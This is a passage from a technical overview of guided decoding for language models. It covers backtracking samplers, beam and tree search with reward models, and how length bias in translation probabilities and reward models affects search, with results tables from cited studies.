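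Errors do not add up in this way if the guide is *consistent*, meaning that its score for each prefix is the average of its scores for that prefix's extensions under the base model. A consistent guide can still be wrong, but its normalisers cancel, so the decoder samples exactly from the global target for a slightly different reward. One way to get such a guide is to train a second language model and use the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. A guide trained directly to predict scores is not guaranteed to be consistent.

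A guide that scores tokens late can be worse than one that scores them slightly inaccurately. Suppose each new token is good or bad, but the guide gives every prefix the score that the prefix without its last token should have had. In Rohatgi and colleagues' version of this example, the scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two. But all the one-token extensions of a prefix get the same score, so the decoder behaves exactly like the unguided base model. A bad token affects the score only one step after the decoder has chosen it, which would still be useful to a decoder that could go back.

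### Random backtracking

The method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, adds one option to stepwise sampling: deleting the last token. It works like this:

1. Give each possible next token $v$ the weight $P(v \mid y_{1:t})\,G([y_{1:t}, v])$, as in ordinary stepwise sampling.
2. Give deletion of the last token the weight $G(y_{1:t})$.
3. Choose among all these moves at random, in proportion to their weights, and repeat.

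If a prefix scores 0.8 but its extensions average 0.2, the decoder deletes the last token with probability $0.8/(0.8+0.2) = 80\%$. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 20%. With a perfect guide, the prefix's score equals the average score of its extensions, so the decoder deletes the last token half the time.

This corrects for errors in the guide's prefix scores. Over a long run, the walk moves from a prefix to its extension as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to the extension's base probability times its guide score. A complete response connects to only one prefix, and its guide score is its true weight. The walk therefore visits complete responses in proportion to $P(y)\,\omega(y)$, whatever scores the guide gives to prefixes.

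Inaccurate prefix scores still slow the walk. If the scores are always within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true values, the number of moves needed for a response of $T$ tokens grows roughly as $T^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$. Even with perfect scores, the walk needs about $T^2$ moves because it goes back half the time. For 100 tokens, that is about 10,000 moves. The walk may also stop on an unfinished response. Rerunning it until it stops on a complete one raises the total to about $T^3$ moves, although a modified walk brings this back to $T^2$.

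The guarantee has two demanding conditions. First, the decoder must have access to the true weight of a complete response, so backtracking can correct errors in scoring prefixes but not errors in scoring complete responses. Second, the guide must be accurate in relative terms, but developers usually train guides to minimise squared error. Suppose exactly one string of 40 zeros and ones is correct. No prefix in the first half of the string has a true value above one in a million, so a guide that scores all of those prefixes as zero has almost no squared error, but it can't help the decoder choose between them.

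A later paper, *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026), applies a related method to models that generate continuous data rather than tokens. With a strongly distorted verifier, the distance from the target fell from 2.78 to 1.07 as the walk returned more samples, from 512 to 32,768. With an exact verifier, the distance reached 1.00. The verifier's errors slowed the sampler down but did not change the distribution it converged to.

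For language, the most informative test used a small model trained to write balanced brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues gave it an unusual opening that it completed correctly only 2.8% of the time, trained a guide for that opening, and drew 3,000 completions of 17 tokens with each method. Cost counts sampled tokens, or moves for the backtracking methods:

| Method | Cost per response | Correct | Distinct correct responses |
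|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Stepwise sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 at every token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 at every token | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| Best of 32 in blocks of 16 tokens | 544 | 58.4% | 130 |
| Backtracking | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| Backtracking with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction. Choosing the best of 8 candidates at every token was the most accurate method, but it kept returning the same few answers. Increasing the number of candidates to 32 lowered accuracy by 5 points, possibly because the larger pool more often included a token that the guide scored too highly. Backtracking was nearly as accurate as the best of 8 and gave far more varied answers.

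Blocks of 16 tokens are almost complete responses, so that row is close to ordinary best-of-32. Its accuracy is about the highest that choosing among 32 complete responses could reach, since each sample from the base model has a 2.8% chance of being correct and 32 samples include a correct one only 60% of the time. Choosing earlier in the text raised accuracy above that limit.

These experiments used small base models, with at most half a billion parameters, and short responses of no more than about 32 tokens. For speed, the experimenters also stopped the walk at the first complete response, which they acknowledge can bias the output.

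### When good responses are rare

The bracket test shows the main weakness of choosing among complete responses. Suppose a good response needs 20 good steps in a row, and the base model takes each with probability one half. Only about one in a million complete samples would be good. A search that could recognise a good step would need to sample each step about twice, or about 40 single-step samples in total.

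A better way of choosing among complete responses cannot remove this gap. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that uses only final rewards needs a number of reward evaluations proportional to how much more probable the favoured responses are under the target than under the base model. That ratio can grow exponentially with response length. Stepwise search has an advantage only when it has a useful prefix score.

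He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, derive guarantees for a beam search that ranks prefixes by the base model's own likelihood and uses the reward model only to choose among the finished responses. They assume that all responses have $L$ tokens and that one response, $y^\star$, is best. They also need a condition called *prefix competitiveness*. At every length $t$, the best response's prefix must be more probable than every other prefix of that length, by a margin $\kappa > 0$ per token:

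$$\frac{1}{t} \log \frac{P(y^\star_{1:t})}{P(y_{1:t})} \ge \kappa \qquad \text{for every } y_{1:t} \ne y^\star_{1:t}$$

The *merci beaucoup* tree does not meet this condition at the first word, where "Many" has a probability of 0.25 and "Thanks" 0.40. He and colleagues show that something like this condition is necessary, because without it a beam of width 1 in some cases misses the best response at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

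The condition is very strong. At full length, it requires the best response to be the mode, and the modes that exact search found in translation were often terrible. The assumption of equal lengths rules out empty outputs, but not other bad modes. The condition also means that the best next token is always the most probable one, so greedy decoding with exact probabilities would return the best response without any reward model. The remaining difficulty in this setting is estimating the probabilities, because He and colleagues assume the decoder can only draw samples from the base model.

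In that setting, they improve on ordinary beam search. If the best next token always has a probability of at least $1/C$, an ordinary beam can need on the order of $C^2$ samples per prefix, because rarely sampled tokens displace the right one. Filtering out tokens that appear too rarely reduces the number to about $C$ when the length is fixed. The filter resembles the constraint that Cohen and Beck put on beam search, which stopped wider beams from lowering quality.

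For $C = 2$ and 100 tokens, the total number of samples is on the order of two million times the beam width, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Best-of-N could need about $2^{100}$ samples. In simulations, the filtered beam's lead was largest when only 1% of complete samples were correct, and it narrowed as that share rose to 30%.

However, the loss caused by reward model error can still grow exponentially with response length. The bound on lost reward includes the term $2\sqrt{\bar{C}}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar{C}$ is one divided by the probability of the best response and $\epsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on base-model samples. If the best response has 20 tokens, each with probability one half, the term is about $2{,}000\,\epsilon$, and drawing more samples does not reduce it. He and colleagues show that the loss is this large in some cases. As with large pools, the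 danger comes from rare responses that the reward model misjudges.

### Tree search against best-of-N

Real mathematics problems give choosing step by step much less of an advantage than the bracket test did. Cinquin and colleagues, whose best-of-8 and beam search results nearly tied, tested several other ways of searching with the same process reward model (PRM) on the same 23 sets of problems:

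| Method | How it uses the PRM | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Scores finished solutions | 72.7% |
| Beam search, width 4 | Keeps the best four partial solutions | 71.9% |
| Greedy, 6 candidates per step | Keeps the best partial solution | 71.6% |
| Greedy, 20 candidates per step | Keeps the best partial solution | 71.2% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Scores finished solutions, then steers towards openings that led to good ones | 71.2% |
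| Best-first search | Always extends the highest-scoring partial solution found so far | 46.0% |

Both greedy searches did significantly worse than best-of-8, though by little more than a point. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did not differ significantly from best-of-8, but all the tree searches generated considerably more text. Best-first search stops at its first complete solution, so it cannot correct a mistake later.

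The base model's ability to solve the mathematics problems explains much of the contrast with the bracket test. Eight samples usually contained a correct solution, so good responses were seldom hard to find. Tree search therefore had little room to improve on the pool, and its reliance on step scores introduced more opportunities for error. This is consistent with the poor results of Snell and colleagues' beam search on easy problems.

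Cinquin and colleagues blame the process reward model (PRM). The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of that difference would occur even with a perfect value function. The study also covers only one base model and one PRM, both with 7 billion parameters.

*PRM-BAS* (2025), which covers reasoning about images and text, likewise found that its PRM was least accurate in the early steps. It therefore starts with a wide beam and narrows it by a fixed amount at each step, which takes less compute than keeping the full width throughout.

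Greater accuracy doesn't help if the PRM measures the wrong thing. Fadeeva and colleagues describe a problem on which beam search kept expanding a recurrence. The steps were correct, but the search never reached the argument about primes and divisibility that would have solved the problem. Adding a score for the likely final outcome fixed this case. In another of their examples, the verifier's scores reflected a misreading of the task, and both guided methods gave a wrong answer, while a simple vote among unguided samples gave the right one.

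Longer reasoning gives a search more chances to make such choices. In *Reasoning Is Not a Race*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that PRM-guided beam search did not consistently beat methods without a PRM on long chains of reasoning. The expected quality of the steps either rose to a peak and then fell, or fell from the start. Their method tries to detect the peak by comparing recent PRM scores, and stops the search there. Across several mathematics benchmarks and model sizes, it did better than both the full guided search and the methods without a PRM.

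## Length bias in likelihoods and in rewards

A search compares texts of different lengths, so its results suffer if the scorer has a *length bias*, meaning that it gives shorter or longer texts higher scores than their quality justifies. Translation models score short outputs too highly, but many reward models do this for long ones, so a length correction that helps in translation can do harm when a reward guides the search.

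### Why translation models favour short outputs

Each added token lowers a text's log-probability, so even a tiny probability of stopping immediately can make the empty output the most probable one. This does not explain why models assign as much probability to early stopping as they do.

One proposed cause is token-by-token normalisation. After any prefix, the probabilities of all continuations must add up to 1, so if the model gives a prefix too much probability, later tokens cannot correct the error. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, call this *label bias* and treat a finished output as its extreme case, because no tokens follow it. Continuing a translation scores better than stopping only if the remaining tokens together have a higher log-probability than stopping does. In one of their examples, the empty translation had a log-probability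 of −10.1, and the correct nine-word translation had fallen below that by the third step. The empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step, so an ordinary beam would have dropped it.

Sountsov and Sarawagi measured how often the right chat reply starts with the more probable token but has the lower total probability, the mismatch described earlier. This happened in 27% of their models' errors on Reddit comments and 21% on film subtitles, and it was more common for longer replies. Over 98% of the wrong replies had a higher probability than the right one, so a wider beam could have fixed almost none of them. However, they counted a reply as wrong if it differed from the one a person had written, and many questions have several good replies.

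If label bias is the cause, models trained on less data should degrade more as the beam widens. Murray and Chiang expected this, but their results don't clearly support it. When they widened the beam from 10 to 150 on Russian–English, BLEU fell by 2.4 points with all the training data, 3.6 with half of it and 1.9 with a tenth.

*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) traces part of the problem to two details of training. The first is label smoothing, a common technique that keeps the model from being too confident by lowering the probability of each correct token by about 5 percentage points. Lowering each token's probability from 0.65 to 0.60, for example, makes a twenty-token translation about five times less probable and a forty-token one about 25 times less probable. The second is that every training sentence ends with the same end token, whatever its length, so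 learning to stop after twenty words also makes the model more likely to stop after none.

The training data can also contain too few long sentences. *Multi-Sentence Resampling* (Provilkov and Malinin, 2021) compared French–English translations at beam widths of 5 and 400. For 3% of sentences, the wider beam returned only the beginning of the narrower beam's translation, such as "I can" in place of "I can do this tomorrow if you wait." These translations averaged 54 tokens at width 5 and 9 at width 400. By an approximate calculation, they lowered the BLEU score for the whole test set by 1.16 points, while all the other translations that got worse lowered it by 0.42.

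The decline began at about 30 tokens, and only 30% of the training sentences were longer than that. In speech recognition, where the training examples were longer, the decline began at about 60 tokens. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sentence length, because a recording has far fewer acceptable transcripts than a sentence has translations.

A change to the training data gives stronger evidence. Provilkov and Malinin joined up to four randomly chosen sentence pairs into one training example, without changing the search. On French–English, the new model did better at a beam width of 800 than the original model at any width. On a much larger English–German dataset, the improvement at wide beams was smaller. Showing the model the existing long sentences more often helped only slightly, probably because there were too few different ones.

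These causes can act together, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes. The data experiment is the most convincing because it changed the suspected cause and measured the effect on wide beams.

### Correcting the score for length

Translation systems usually correct the score and leave the model alone. Let $s(y)$ be the log-probability of an output and $m$ its number of tokens. The three common corrections are:

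$$\frac{s(y)}{m}, \qquad s(y)\,\frac{(5+1)^\alpha}{(5+m)^\alpha}, \qquad s(y) + \gamma m$$

The first, *length normalisation*, gives the average log-probability per token. The second comes from Google's translation system, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The third, a *word reward*, adds a constant $\gamma$ for every token.

In the earlier example, a good twenty-token translation scored −10.2 and the empty output scored higher, at −9.2. Length normalisation and the word reward both reverse this ranking. Length normalisation changes the scores to −0.51 and −9.2, counting the end token as the empty output's only token. With $\gamma = 0.64$, the word reward raises the good translation to 2.6 and the empty output to −8.6.

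Murray and Chiang tuned $\gamma$ by raising it when the outputs were shorter than the human translations and lowering it when they were longer. Their Russian–English results were:

| Score | BLEU, width 10 | BLEU, width 100 | BLEU, width 1,000 | Length ratio, width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 24.9 | 23.3 | 3.7 | 0.31 |
| Length normalisation | 26.2 | 26.3 | 25.3 | 1.02 |
| Word reward | 26.5 | 26.5 | 25.7 | 1.02 |

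Most of the beam search curse in these systems was a problem of length. Without a correction, 37.3% of the outputs at beam width 1,000 were empty. For sentences of at most ten words, the uncorrected system lost less than 2 BLEU points between widths 10 and 1,000, compared with over 20 on the whole test set. BLEU penalises short output, but METEOR, another overlap metric, showed the same collapse and recovery.

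The corrections have side effects. Length normalisation raises the score of any output that gains a token more probable than its average, so if that average is 0.6, the decoder can improve the score by adding words with a probability above 0.6. A word reward raises the score whenever the new token's probability exceeds $e^{-\gamma}$, which is 0.53 for $\gamma = 0.64$. The best $\gamma$ also varied with beam width and language pair, ranging from 0.35 to 1.20 at width 10 alone. Sountsov and Sarawagi found that length normalisation produced longer chat replies but made the model less accurate when the right reply was short.

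Dividing by length can overcorrect badly when some tokens are nearly certain. In *LBR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that recommend products by generating their titles, with beam search restricted to catalogue titles. Summed log-probability favoured short titles, but dividing by length favoured long ones. Once the first few words of a long title have identified the product, the remaining tokens have a probability near 1, which raises the average. Suppose a short title has three tokens at 0.2, and a long one has three at 0.15 and seven at 0.99. The short title is more probable, but its average log-probability is −1.61, compared with −0.58 for the long one.

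Their remedy measures length in choices instead of tokens. A step with $n$ permitted tokens counts as $\log_2 n$, so a forced token adds nothing. This depends on having a catalogue that limits which tokens are permitted. In open-ended text, the whole vocabulary is available at every step, so every token adds the same amount.

### Stopping rules

Correcting the score for length also affects when beam search can safely stop. With plain log-probability, it can stop once its top candidate is complete, because every other candidate scores lower and adding tokens cannot raise its score. With length normalisation, an unfinished candidate can still overtake the complete one by adding probable tokens.

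Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, derived a stopping rule for beam search that scores outputs by average log-probability per token. If the best unfinished prefix has log-probability $s_t$ and no output may exceed $R$ tokens, no completion can average more than $s_t / R$. The search can stop when this bound falls to the best average among finished outputs. For example, if a finished translation averages −0.6 and $R$ is 30, the search must continue until $s_t$ falls to −18.

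They also predicted the right length from the source sentence and used it to limit the correction. A *bounded word reward* adds $r$ per token only up to the predicted length $L$, so the decoder gains nothing by padding beyond it. Their simplest method, BP-Norm, adds BLEU's own penalty for short output to the average log-probability:

$$\frac{s(y)}{m} + \min\left(1 - \frac{L}{m},\, 0\right)$$

The table gives Chinese–English test results at beam widths of about 40, except for the first row, which uses width 5:

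| Method | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 32.88 | 0.87 |
| Length normalisation | 34.26 | 0.88 |
| Length normalisation with the new stopping rule | 35.14 | 0.91 |
| Bounded word reward, predicted length | 36.13 | 0.97 |
| BP-Norm | 36.22 | 0.99 |

The stopping rule alone added 0.9 points, so part of the apparent failure of length normalisation came from ending the search too soon. The larger gains came from giving the decoder a target length, which is practical in translation because the source sentence is a good guide to output length.

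### Exact search at a fixed length

Exact search can test whether a correction removes the flaw in the scoring model or only keeps a limited search from reaching it. Stahlberg and Byrne first required every translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source. This ruled out empty outputs, but many of the resulting translations were only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source, because the model favoured short outputs in general.

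They then ran exact search with length normalisation and at fixed lengths. These searches are much slower, and the results cover only the 48.3% of test sentences that they could finish:

| Search | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Beam width 10, no correction | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Beam width 10, length normalisation | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Exact, no correction | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact, length normalisation | 36.4 | 1.03 |
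| Exact, same length as the beam search output | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, same length as the human translation | 37.9 | 1.01 |

Length normalisation recovered most of the loss, but exact search still scored 0.6 points below plain beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that the correction does not repair the underlying model. The table also suggests a narrower explanation, that the remaining loss comes from the normalised score itself, which made the outputs slightly too long. Normalisation lowered beam search's score by about the same amount, and switching from beam search to exact search did not lower it further.

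A correct average length can also hide wrong lengths for individual sentences. For example, if one translation is 20% too long and another 20% too short, their average length ratio is 1.00. Fixing each output at the length of the human translation raised BLEU by 1.5 points over length normalisation, to 37.9. No real system has this information, and BLEU tends to be higher when lengths match, so this score is not an achievable target.

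Among translations of the same length as the beam search output, the most probable one was as good as that output. So on these sentences, exhaustive search made translations worse almost entirely by changing their length. The half of the test set missing from this comparison probably contains most of the long sentences, for which the most probable translation is most often empty.

Yoshida and colleagues likewise found that the most probable output of a given length was usually fluent if that length was long enough. *Making the Most of your Model* describes ten sentences for which the most probable output of any length was empty. For eight of them, the most probable twelve-token output was grammatical but too short to include everything in the source. Exact search was too slow to reach the length of a full translation, so these sentences, where the problem is worst, remain untested at that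 length.

### Reward models that favour long responses

Reward models get their length bias from the preference data. Annotators often choose the longer of two responses, sometimes for its extra detail, and a reward model can learn to reward the length itself. Its score is not a sum of negative terms, so it does not automatically fall as a response gets longer.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measured this on pairs of dialogue responses. The preferred response was the longer one in 58% of the test pairs, so a scorer that only counted tokens would be right 58% of the time. They compared ordinary reward models with versions trained to ignore length:

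| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

When the better response was shorter, the ordinary Gemma model did worse than a coin toss. Its overall accuracy of 66.4% concealed this.

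The correction trains a small network to predict the reward from the number of tokens alone, then retrains the reward model on the preference data while penalising any correlation with that prediction. The predicted reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct too little among short responses or too much among long ones.

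In best-of-8 selection, the correction shortened the average response from 148 to 125 tokens for Qwen and from 179 to 123 for Gemma. GPT-4 compared the selected responses with those of the model before selection. Adjusted for GPT-4's bias toward longer responses, the correction raised the win rate from 68.3% to 72.6% for Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% for Gemma. The unadjusted win rates also rose by 2 to 3 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on the adjustment. A simple penalty per token raised Qwen's adjusted win rate by one point and left Gemma's almost unchanged.

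Removing all correlation with length may remove some information about quality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often have good reasons to prefer a more detailed answer, and that users sometimes ask for a long one.

### Wordy steps in mathematical solutions

A correlation between length and reward could mean that longer text is better. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, separated length from quality by lengthening the steps of mathematical solutions without changing their meaning. They either repeated each step or had a language model rewrite it in more words, keeping any mistakes. In a manual check of 300 pairs, the two versions had the same meaning in 95.3% of cases. The process reward model (PRM) consistently gave the longer versions higher scores. Since the reasoning was the same, the extra words must have caused the increase.

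Their correction, also called CoLD, combines a per-token penalty with a second network, the *bias estimator*, which learns to predict the part of the score that depends on wordiness. The estimator receives a noisy version of the text, which makes the reasoning harder to evaluate. CoLD then subtracts the estimator's prediction from the PRM's score. In the full version, the PRM and the estimator train together.

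They tested CoLD with best-of-16 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using solutions from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3:

| Scorer | Accuracy | Mean length of chosen solutions |
|---|---|---|
| PRM alone | 44.8% | 556 tokens |
| PRM with a penalty per token | 44.8% | 495 |
| CoLD with the PRM left unchanged | 48.0% | 370 |
| CoLD with joint training | 49.2% | 313 |

Each pool contained eight original solutions and a lengthened copy of each. Much of the fall in length could therefore come from CoLD choosing an original over its copy, and the reduction would probably be smaller in an ordinary pool. But a copy is almost always correct when its original is and wrong when its original is wrong, so the gain in accuracy must have come from choosing different solutions, not shorter versions of the same ones.

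Accuracy rose much less for the two other base models, from 37.0% to 37.2% and from 30.4% to 31.4%, although the chosen solutions were again far shorter. So length bias sometimes made the PRM choose a wrong solution, but often it only made the chosen solution longer. Zheng and colleagues also saw the uncorrected PRM's accuracy fall at some larger pool sizes and attributed this to length bias, but other scorer errors can produce the same decline.

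### Combining the scores of several steps

A PRM returns one score per step, so ranking complete solutions requires a rule for combining them. The rule can introduce a length bias of its own, even if every step score is accurate. Suppose solution A has three steps that score 0.90 each, and solution B has ten that score 0.95 each. Solution C has a mistaken step that scores 0.10, followed by nine steps that score 0.98 each.

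| Rule | A: three steps | B: ten steps | C: ten steps, one wrong | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.08 | A, B, C |
| Sum | 2.70 | 9.50 | 8.92 | B, C, A |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.89 | B, A, C |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | B, A, C |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 | C, B, A |

The product behaves like a translation model's probability, since each further step can only lower it. Taking its logarithm and dividing by the number of steps removes the preference for shorter solutions and ranks B first, as length normalisation would. Whether B should rank first depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. In that case A, the shorter solution, is the better choice.

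If each score instead estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, the product counts the same uncertainty at every step. B's chance of success would be 0.95 throughout, but its product would be 0.60. The last score is the natural choice in this case because it is based on the whole solution. It is misleading if the PRM's score depends mainly on the latest step, as in C, where the final line looks correct despite an earlier mistake.

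The sum has the opposite bias from the product, since every step with a positive score raises it, even a useless one. The mean doesn't favor length as such, but easy steps can offset the effect of a mistake. Ten more steps at 0.98 would raise C's mean to 0.94, above A's, without correcting anything.

The minimum, which Zheng and colleagues used, catches the mistake in C however many good steps surround it. But random errors in the scores bias it slightly towards solutions with fewer steps. If every step is correct and scores 0.95 plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the lowest score averages 0.925 over three steps and 0.904 over ten. Combined with a PRM that overrates wordy steps, the minimum would tend to favour a few long steps over many short ones. Dividing the same solution into steps differently can also change its rank.

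### Comparing prefixes of unequal length

Ordinary beam search in translation avoids part of this problem by comparing unfinished prefixes only with others of the same token length. Stahlberg and Byrne identify this restriction as a major source of search errors. It also protects translation quality, because the model often gives its highest scores to short outputs.

A search over sentences or reasoning steps usually compares prefixes with the same number of segments, but their token counts can differ widely. If one prefix has 40 tokens, another has 120, and each token has a probability of 0.6, their log-probabilities are about −20 and −61. When the decoder adds the reward with a weight of 1.5, as *ARGS* does, the longer prefix needs a reward about 27 points higher to match the shorter one's score. When the decoder uses the reward alone, the longer prefix can score higher if the reward is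 biased towards long text.

Dividing by length does not solve this, because length is a poor measure of progress. The 40-token prefix may have almost solved the problem, while the 120-token prefix may only have restated it. Fixed blocks equalise token counts but not progress. CARDS raises its reward target as the text grows, which accounts for an average effect of length, but two prefixes of the same length still have the same target regardless of their progress.

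In principle, a good value function allows prefixes of different lengths to be compared fairly, because it predicts the final score for each. But if the final scorer is biased towards long responses, an accurate value function will give higher values to prefixes that lead to them. A developer therefore has to correct the final scorer before training the value function on its scores.

### Which corrections carry over

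Length normalisation does not carry over to a reward model trained on comparisons, because its scores have no natural zero. Suppose a 100-token response has a reward of 3 and a 200-token response has a reward of 4. Divided by length, the rewards are 0.03 and 0.02, so the shorter response ranks higher. Subtracting 10 from every reward leaves the model's predicted preferences unchanged, but the divided scores become −0.07 and −0.03, so the longer response ranks higher.

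Adding or subtracting a fixed amount per token avoids this problem, because adding a constant to every reward then leaves the ranking unchanged. Translation's word reward, a fixed bonus per word, can therefore be reused as a penalty by reversing its sign. The evidence for a single fixed penalty is weak, since it shortened the chosen responses in both sets of experiments but barely improved their quality. Methods that learned how the score varied with length or wordiness did better.

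A length correction must counter the bias of the scorer it is applied to. If best-of-N ranks complete responses by log-probability plus reward, the log-probability's bias toward short responses and the reward's bias toward long ones work in opposite directions, so correcting only one could make the combined bias worse. Token-level guidance compares extensions of equal length, so length affects its choices mainly through the decision of when to end the text and through any prefix scores that depend on length.

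Predicted lengths are harder to reuse. A source sentence limits the length of its translation, but a correct proof or a helpful answer can be short or long. The stopping rule that Yang and colleagues derived is similarly hard to reuse because it needs a known bound on how much the score can still increase, which most reward models lack.

Wide search harms translation mainly through length, but the evidence suggests that this problem is largely a symptom of how the model distributes probability. SCONES, which gives each token a separate probability, made exact search nearly as good as beam search without any length correction. Length corrections also leave other faults in place. The copied sentence in the earlier example has an average log-probability of −0.24, against −0.51 for a good translation of the same length, so the copy still scores higher after normalisation.

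The lengthened steps in *CoLD* are direct evidence that length can cause errors in reward models' scores. Length can't be the only cause, because Snell and colleagues' search returned both very short solutions and repetitive ones. One way to measure how much length contributes would be to group the candidates by length and widen the search within each group, much as Stahlberg and Byrne did with exact search. If quality still fell, correcting for length would not be enough.
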